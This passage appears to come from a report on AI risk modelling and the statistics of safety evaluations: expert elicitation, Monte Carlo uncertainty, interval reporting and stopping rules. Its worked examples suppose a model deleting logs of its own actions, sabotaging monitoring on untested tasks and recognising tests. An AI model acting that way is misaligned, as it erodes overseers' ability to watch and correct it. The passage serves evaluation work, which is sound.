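1. **Set a baseline.** The team estimates the four factors for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI, using incident data, case studies and a review by one expert per scenario.
2. **Split the attack into steps.** The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so the probabilities multiply, each one conditional on the step before.
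3. **Choose an indicator of AI capability.** The models use two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition problems) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The indicator is the hardest task that an AI model can solve.
4. **Ask experts what the indicator implies.** For each factor and each of five tasks, experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
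5. **Combine the answers.** A computer fits a distribution to each answer, draws a value for every factor, multiplies them and repeats this many times. This is Monte Carlo sampling, and the spread of the products is the uncertainty in the total.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each quantity is a node with its own probability distribution, and arrows show which other nodes that distribution depends on. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the total damage. When a new AI model solves a harder task, the evaluator updates the score and recalculates the total damage without consulting the experts again.

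Murray and colleagues have the computer take every factor in a repetition from the same expert, which preserves the tendency of a pessimist about one factor to be pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one expert puts three factors at 1 each and another puts them at 3 each. Sampling one expert at a time gives a product of 1 or 27, with a mean of 14. Picking an expert afresh for each factor would lower the mean to 8 and the chance of 27 from 50% to 12.5%.

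In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage with the best AI of October 2025 was higher than the baseline. The team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, which weakens this result as evidence of AI uplift. The benchmarks also omit a skill that attackers need in some scenarios, since neither tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access).

### How the experts and the AI estimators compared

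The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. These experts estimated the factors for one scenario (ransomware attacks on small companies), discussed their reasons in a workshop, and estimated again. One scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so it can require each expert to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, so quantities were the main source of disagreement about what AI adds. Murray and colleagues point out that part of the difference may arise simply because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

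They also checked whether the experts' ranges were sensible. Someone far from the group's average should normally give a wider range than someone close to it. Among the nine experts, the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they were far from the average. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked.

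To cover the other scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the two sets of estimates can be compared:

| | AI estimators compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities | often lower, by up to 70% |
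| Disagreement within the group | smaller |
| Effect of a harder benchmark task | estimated risk sometimes falls |
| Increase in total risk | smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |

The last row matters most, since human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. If the AI estimators underestimate quantities in every scenario, the other eight totals are too low as well. The AI estimators' closer agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because all five are roles played by one model and can easily share its errors. It is also inconsistent for the estimated risk to fall when the task gets harder, because the instructions specified that the imagined attacker's AI could also solve all the easier tasks.

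### Multiplying three uncertain factors

A small example shows how such uncertainties combine. Suppose an evaluator wants the expected number of successful attacks of some kind per year, and has these 90% ranges:

| Factor | Median | 90% range | Uncertain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 0.67 to 6 | 3 times either way |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.5% | 0.05% to 5% | 10 times either way |
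| Uplift from AI | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 | 2 times either way |

The median of the product is 2 × 0.005 × 1.4 = 0.014, or one success in about 70 years. Multiplying the three uncertainties would give 60 times either way, but that assumes all three factors are at the same extreme together. If the factors are independent and their logarithms follow normal distributions, the squares of the logarithms add:

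√((ln 3)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 2)²) = √(1.21 + 5.30 + 0.48) = 2.64, and e^2.64 ≈ 14

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 14 in either direction, with a 90% range of 0.001 to 0.2 successes per year. Uncertainty about success without AI contributes about three quarters of the total (5.30 of 6.99).

| What the evaluator learns | Remaining uncertainty, either way | Mean divided by median |
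|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 14 times | 3.6 |
| The exact uplift | 13 times | 3.3 |
| The exact number of attempts | 11 times | 2.9 |
| The exact chance of success without AI | 3.7 times | 1.4 |

A perfect uplift trial would reduce the total uncertainty only from a factor of 14 to 13. If the evaluator also knew the number of attempts exactly, a factor of 10 would remain. Reducing the largest uncertainty from a factor of 10 to 3 would instead bring the total down to 5.5. An evaluator should therefore identify the most uncertain quantity before paying for a bigger trial. The example leaves out the damage per attack. If that were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction, annual damage would be uncertain by a factor of 22.

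The last column of the table matters for decisions based on expected harm. The distribution of the product has a long upper tail, which raises the mean above the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2). On the log scale, the 90% range extends 2.64 on either side of the median, or 1.645 standard deviations, so σ is 2.64/1.645 = 1.61 and the ratio is 3.6. The mean is 0.051 successes per year, or about one every 20 years, while the median is one every 70 years.

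The worst 5% of outcomes contribute nearly half of that mean, so a small change in the assumed tail can change the mean a lot. If the range for success without AI were 20 times either way instead of 10, the mean would double to 0.10, even with every best guess unchanged. In SaferAI's results for ransomware, the mean total risk based on human experts' estimates also lay above the middle half of the distribution. For quantities, SaferAI fitted distributions with a fixed maximum, which rules out more extreme values, so the choice of distribution deserves a sensitivity analysis.

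### The increase that AI causes

The 0.051 successes per year include attacks that would have succeeded without AI. A decision about releasing a model depends on the increase caused by AI, and the uplift matters far more for that than it appears to in the table. Without AI, the mean would be 0.033, so the AI adds about 0.018 on average. There is a 21% chance that the uplift is below 1, in which case the AI makes attackers less successful. The increase would be zero if a trial established that the uplift was 1, and 0.06 if it established that the uplift was 2.8.

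An evaluator should report the total probability of harm and the increase due to AI separately, because a trial can settle whether there is any increase even if it hardly narrows the estimate of the total. The example also assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. If easier attacks attract more attackers, the increase is larger, and neither a benchmark nor a trial with recruited novices can measure that effect.

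### Objections to the risk models

**Experts can share errors.** The nine experts read mostly the same reports and discussed their answers with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent experts would be. The sampling method reduces this problem by keeping the experts' disagreement in the result instead of averaging it away. But it can't add uncertainty that none of them expressed, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth.

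Errors can also be correlated between factors. An expert who overestimates how useful AI is will probably overestimate both the number of attacks and their success. In the three-factor example, this makes a large difference:

| Correlation between the logarithms of the factors | Uncertainty of the product, either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 times | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 31 times | 9.0 |
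| 1 | 60 times | 22 |

Sampling one expert at a time captures the correlation from differences between experts, but it misses any correlation within a single expert's uncertainty, except for what the shared benchmark score explains.

**Scenarios are missing.** Nine scenarios can't cover every cyberattack, and the team favoured types with a record of past incidents, so a new kind of attack made possible by AI is likely to be absent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that the set need only represent a sufficiently large part of the risk. That is enough for comparing two AI models or two safeguards, but not for claiming that total risk is below a threshold, because the missing scenarios can only add to the total.

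**Long chains of claims reduce confidence.** If a conclusion requires ten independent claims to be true, its probability is about 90% when each claim has a probability of 99%, and about 60% when each has a probability of 95%. Murray and colleagues concede in the companion paper that this problem partly applies to their method, but they believe that giving every factor a range and sampling from all of them still permits confident claims about the total. This works for uncertainty in the numbers, since a wide enough range can include the true value, but it doesn't account for mistakes in the structure, such as including a step that attackers can skip. Splitting an attack into more steps can also lower the estimate without any new evidence, as flat priors on chains of steps do. The chance that the underlying test was invalid adds one more factor.

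**The numbers look more precise than they are.** A reader may remember "$3.6 million a year" and forget the range. One alternative is to report only broad bands. The companion paper describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues whose bands span orders of magnitude. An uncertainty of 14 times either way covers more than two orders of magnitude. The modellers advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. They defend publishing them because exact figures let experts find the particular estimate they disagree on, which is hard to do with a phrase like "significantly higher risk".

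They add that numbers can be checked. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly damage does not rise, someone can review the model. This argument works well for ransomware attacks, which happen often enough to count. For a biological attack, the main check is the absence of recent cases, which gives only an upper bound on the rate. By the rule of three, 30 years without an attack would put that bound at 10% a year, and capable AI models were available in only the last few of those years.

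## Reporting the interval and deciding with it

Most people who use a risk estimate did not help produce it, so they can check it only if the evaluators publish the data and every choice that affected the answer. Many published analyses leave these out. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian papers, of which 56% did not give the numbers that define the prior and 88% did not test how much the prior affected the results. According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 AI benchmark papers report any statistics.

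### What a reader needs to redo the calculation

Kruschke's guidelines cover the statistical side: the model, the computation, the posterior, any decision, the sensitivity analysis and the code. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cover the test itself. Their standard has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and most apply to other dangers too. Together, and with what small samples require, they suggest this checklist:

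1. The estimand: the rate on these tasks, on tasks like these or in deployment.
2. The number of tasks, the number of runs on each, and the failures on each.
3. The scoring rule, the judge, how often the judge agreed with people, and what happened to disputed runs.
4. The exact model version, its active safeguards, its tools and computing budget, and the elicitation methods.
5. The rule for ending the test, and any other tests, prompts or model versions that the evaluators tried.
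6. The statistical model and the prior, with the reasons for the prior and when the evaluators chose it.
7. The estimate and the interval, with its level and type.
8. The results under other reasonable priors and scoring decisions.
9. The errors that the interval leaves out.
10. The decision, its threshold, and whether the evaluators set the threshold before seeing the results.

The type of interval matters when the posterior is lopsided. After 2 failures in 60 runs, with a uniform prior, the 95% interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end runs from 1.0% to 11.3%. The *highest-density interval*, the shortest one containing 95% of the probability, runs from 0.5% to 10.1%. Both are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one the evaluators used may mistake the difference for an error.

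The fifth item is the easiest to omit without anyone noticing. Kruschke assumes that researchers report all their relevant analyses, and says that the guidelines aren't designed to prevent selective reporting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, helps here by advising evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

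Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a bioweapons test. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold them if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and contributes a statement to the report.

### Two reports of the same result

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will delete the logs of its own actions. The model does so in 2 of 60 runs, and the developer's limit is a failure rate of 5%. A poor report might read:

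> The model tampered with its logs in 3.3% of runs (± 2.3%), which is below our 5% threshold. We consider this risk low.

The 2.3 is a standard error, but a reader could easily take it for a 95% interval. Even the upper end of that range, 5.6%, is above the limit. The reader can't tell how many runs there were, who scored them or whether "this risk" refers to the test or to real use. A better report of the same result takes about 200 words:

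> We tested version 2.1 of the model, with safeguards off, on 60 office tasks in which it could delete its logs. It made one attempt at each task, with a budget of 5 million tokens. We fixed the number of runs, the scoring rule and the prior in advance, and ran no other tests of this behaviour. Two reviewers read every transcript and agreed on two failures. They disagreed about a third transcript, which we counted as harmless. We estimate the failure rate on tasks like these at 4.8%, with a 95% credible interval from 1.0% to 11.3% (equal tails, uniform prior, independent runs). The probability that the rate exceeds our 5% limit is 41%. The table shows how other assumptions change these figures. The interval does not account for the model recognising the test, stronger elicitation or differences between our tasks and real use. We have not shown that the rate is below 5%, so we will keep the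 logs on a server that the model cannot reach. The transcripts and code are available to outside reviewers.

| Assumption | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, two failures | 4.8% | 1.0% to 11.3% | 41% |
| Jeffreys prior | 4.1% | 0.7% to 10.3% | 30% |
| Previous model's 60 clean runs at half weight | 3.3% | 0.7% to 7.7% | 16% |
| Disputed transcript counted as a failure | 6.5% | 1.8% to 13.7% | 64% |

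The classification of the disputed transcript affects the answer more than the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors does. A report that gave only the total of two failures would have hidden this judgement, which is the most important one in the analysis.

### Matching the summary to the decision

Kruschke separates the posterior, which depends on the data and the prior, from the decision rule, which also depends on the costs of different mistakes. People who agree on the posterior can still disagree about what to do. With the main analysis in the table, three people with different responsibilities could reach three different conclusions:

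| Question | Summary to use | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the test shown that the rate is below 5%? | One-sided 95% upper bound | 10.0% | No |
| Will failures average no more than 500 in 10,000 uses? | Posterior mean | 4.8%, or 484 failures | Yes |
| Is a $100,000 safeguard worth buying if a rate above 5% would cost $400,000? | Probability that the rate is above 5% | 41% | Yes |

The first person would hold back the model, the second would release it as it is, and the third would release it with the safeguard.

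The upper bound suits a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is a poor estimate of the likely harm, because the true rate has only a 5% chance of being at least that high. The bound also depends heavily on the number of runs. Even with no further failures, the developer would need 124 runs in total to bring the frequentist upper bound below 5%.

The posterior mean suits losses that add up, such as the cost of repairing each deleted log, because the expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the mean, however uncertain the rate is. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, a second adds little to the loss, so the evaluator should instead calculate the chance of at least one failure in the planned number of uses.

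The probability of exceeding a threshold suits a loss that occurs only on one side of the threshold, such as a contractual penalty. If the safeguard would prevent the whole loss, it is worth buying when that probability is greater than the safeguard's cost divided by the loss, which is 25% here. Someone who stands to lose a million dollars should buy it at 10%.

Only the first answer is the same under all four assumptions in the sample report. Counting the disputed transcript as a failure raises the expected number of failures to 645, which is over the budget. Giving the previous model's runs half weight lowers the 41% to 16%, so the safeguard is not worth buying. Evaluators should therefore repeat both the estimate and the decision under each prior, a step included in Kruschke's checklist.

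### Checking results as they arrive

Frontier runs are expensive, so evaluators have good reason to look at the results early and stop when the answer seems clear. Stopping this way can invalidate a confidence interval. Suppose a developer will release a model once the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 10%, and recalculates the bound after every run. The model passes if it has no failures after 29 runs, one after 46, two after 61 or three after 76.

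If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, a single test of fixed length would wrongly pass the model at most 5% of the time. If the developer checks after every run, the chance of a wrong pass is 4.7% by run 29 and 10.3% by run 76. With unlimited runs, the developer would eventually get a pass. The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks and divide the permitted error among them. With four checks at 1.25% each, the total chance of a wrong pass is at most 5%, but a model with no failures then needs 42 runs to pass instead of 29.

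The reason for stopping can change a confidence bound even when the data are identical. If the developer planned 60 runs and saw two failures, the upper bound is 10.1%. If the developer planned to stop at the second failure and it came on run 60, the bound is 7.8%, because it is now calculated from the number of runs needed to reach two failures. The Bayesian bound from a uniform prior is 10.0% in both cases.

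Under the *stopping rule principle*, a Bayesian evaluator can stop at any time without changing the calculation, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). But this doesn't limit how often a Bayesian interval is wrong at a particular true failure rate. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior and passes a model as soon as the posterior probability that its failure rate exceeds 10% drops below 5%. The evaluator could pass the model after 2 failures in 60 runs. If the true rate is 10%, this evaluator will wrongly pass the model about 11% of the time by run 75.

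Both statements are true because they describe different collections of tests. If the failure rates of the tested models are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, fewer than 5% of the models that pass have a rate above 10%. If a developer keeps submitting variants with rates close to 10%, the prior is wrong and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed. Evaluators who stop early therefore need to defend their prior more carefully, and they should report the stopping rule even if their calculation doesn't use it.

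### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Pilditch, who works at AISI, designed a stopping method called optstop, which ends testing when the credible interval is narrower than a limit set by the evaluator, whether or not the result is favourable. In the published tests, the limit was five percentage points for a 97% interval. The 2-in-60 result has an interval more than ten points wide, so testing would continue under that limit.

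The software applies the rule to each task and, using a hierarchical model, to each group of tasks. It can end the test before reaching the limit if an interval has almost stopped shrinking. Evaluators should run the tasks in random order, because a test that starts with the easy ones could stop before it reaches the hard ones.

Pilditch tested the method in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. He ran every test in full and then calculated where optstop would have ended it. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three settings, there was not enough data to establish that the shortened and full tests gave equivalent results, but a pooled analysis of all nine found no important difference.

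Stopping early creates a risk for safety tests. In the setting with the largest saving, optstop would have stopped after 54 of 2,000 attempts, so at least 146 of the 200 questions would never have run. That is acceptable when only the average matters. But if the model would sabotage its monitoring only on one of the untested tasks, the evaluator will miss it.

A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulations with moderate differences between questions, 94% intervals for yes-or-no results contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. He says that the method guarantees an interval's width but not its coverage.

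If the estimated rate of a dangerous behaviour is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so testing continues for longer. In a simplified version with one failure rate and a uniform prior, a test with no failures would stop after 68 runs without this precaution and after 348 with it. By the rule of three, 348 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.9%. The nine main settings did not test this precaution, because even the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately. For a capability that matters even at a rate of one in 1,000, an evaluator would need a much smaller limit on the interval's width or one of the methods for rare failures.

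### Reporting the worst of many tests

Developers often run dozens of tests and highlight the most alarming result. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% on each of 20 tests, with 60 runs per test. Any one test has a 3.2% chance of producing four or more failures, but there is a 48% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

If the evaluator uses a uniform prior and ignores the other 19 tests, four failures in 60 runs give a 95% credible interval that starts at 2.7%, which is above the true rate. An interval calculated this way for the worst result would miss the true rate in about half of such studies, compared with only 3.2% of the time for a test chosen in advance. Choosing the best result causes the opposite, more dangerous error. If a developer tries several model versions and reports the one with the fewest failures, that version's true failure rate is probably higher than the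 reported one.

Evaluators still have good reasons to report the worst result. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who had tested 14 models, argues that averages hide how severe failures are. A system that rarely fails but sometimes deletes a production database may be less acceptable than one that often makes harmless mistakes. The comment recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

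That is sensible as long as the report also states how many tests there were. A hierarchical model or fresh runs can then give a fairer estimate. When comparing several models, Arawjo's evalstats software widens the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons and groups models that the data can't distinguish.

### What developers and regulators do about uncertainty

Developers often compare test scores with a threshold, but a score just below it may be only weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability, which would "rule out" one, and whether they chose these scores before the test. In one of their examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because the test is easier than the real work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has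 those skills, so more testing is needed.

The standard also asks for uncertainty measures, and evaluators need to apply the two requirements together. If the test has 48 questions and the model answers 28 correctly, its score of 58% is below the 60% threshold, but the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 71%. For the one-sided 95% upper bound to fall below 60%, the model would have to answer 23 or fewer questions correctly.

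A developer in this position can say that it "cannot rule out" the capability and add safeguards as a precaution. This policy is reasonable when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they could prevent, and it doesn't require proof of danger. But the phrase is too vague to describe the evidence. After 50 runs without a failure, a developer with a uniform prior can't rule out a failure rate above 5% at the 95% level, though the probability of such a rate is only 7%. After 2 failures in 60 runs, the developer can't rule it out either, but the probability is 41%. Readers need the probability to tell a nearly finished safety case from an alarming result.

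OpenAI's warning about Astra's clean alignment tests concerns settings outside those tests. Readers also need the number of runs and an upper bound on the failure rate to judge how strong the evidence is for the settings that were tested.

The policies that set developers' thresholds are often vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. An interval is of little use to a company that hasn't set a threshold to compare it with. The study assessed written commitments, so a company may have clearer limits internally.

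The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in numbers or in words. The code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a table with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

The code is stricter about how developers use the estimate. They must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. For each relevant evaluation, they must give regulators at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

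The section on safety margins requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. An interval could help set it. In the sample report, the gap between the 4.8% estimate and the 10.0% upper bound is a margin for sampling error, and the developer has to add more for weak elicitation and everything else the interval omits.

US guidance is voluntary and still developing. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency opened a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, as ExecutiveGov reports, and advises evaluators not to generalise a result beyond what the test covered. For small safety tests, an interval is better because the usual standard error is zero when a test finds no failures.

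An official could read all of this and still not know what to do with a wide interval. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, left the interpretation of results out of its guidance.

### Whether numbers inform or mislead

Supporters of numerical intervals point out that words can hide disagreement. Two officials may agree that a failure is "unlikely" when one means 2% and the other means 30%, and discover the difference only when they have to make a decision. With a published posterior, each can apply their own threshold instead of accepting the developer's view of which risks are worth taking. Numbers also help officials decide when to gather more evidence, which a label like "moderate risk" does not. A 41% chance of exceeding the limit, for example, is a good reason to run another hundred tests.

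The argument against reporting an interval is that it makes the part of the uncertainty that statisticians can calculate look like all of it. Suppose the developer expands the test to 1,200 independent runs and sees 40 failures. The interval shrinks to between 2.5% and 4.5%, which is below the limit. But if there is a 10% chance that the model recognised the test, and in that case it would fail in 20% of real uses, the expected failure rate in real use is 5.0%. The extra runs make the report look more authoritative without reducing the uncertainty about whether the model recognised the test. A busy official is likely to remember the interval but forget the caveats below it.

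This objection is right about the danger, but replacing the interval with "low risk" would not help, because the developer would base those words on the same possibly invalid test. Evaluators should instead say that the interval covers only the failure rate in the test, and state the main omitted error in the same sentence, as in "between 2.5% and 4.5% if the model did not recognise the test".

When nearly all the inputs are guesses, as they can be in an estimate of annual damage, a broad band describes the evidence better than a figure with two significant digits, as long as the developer also publishes the inputs.
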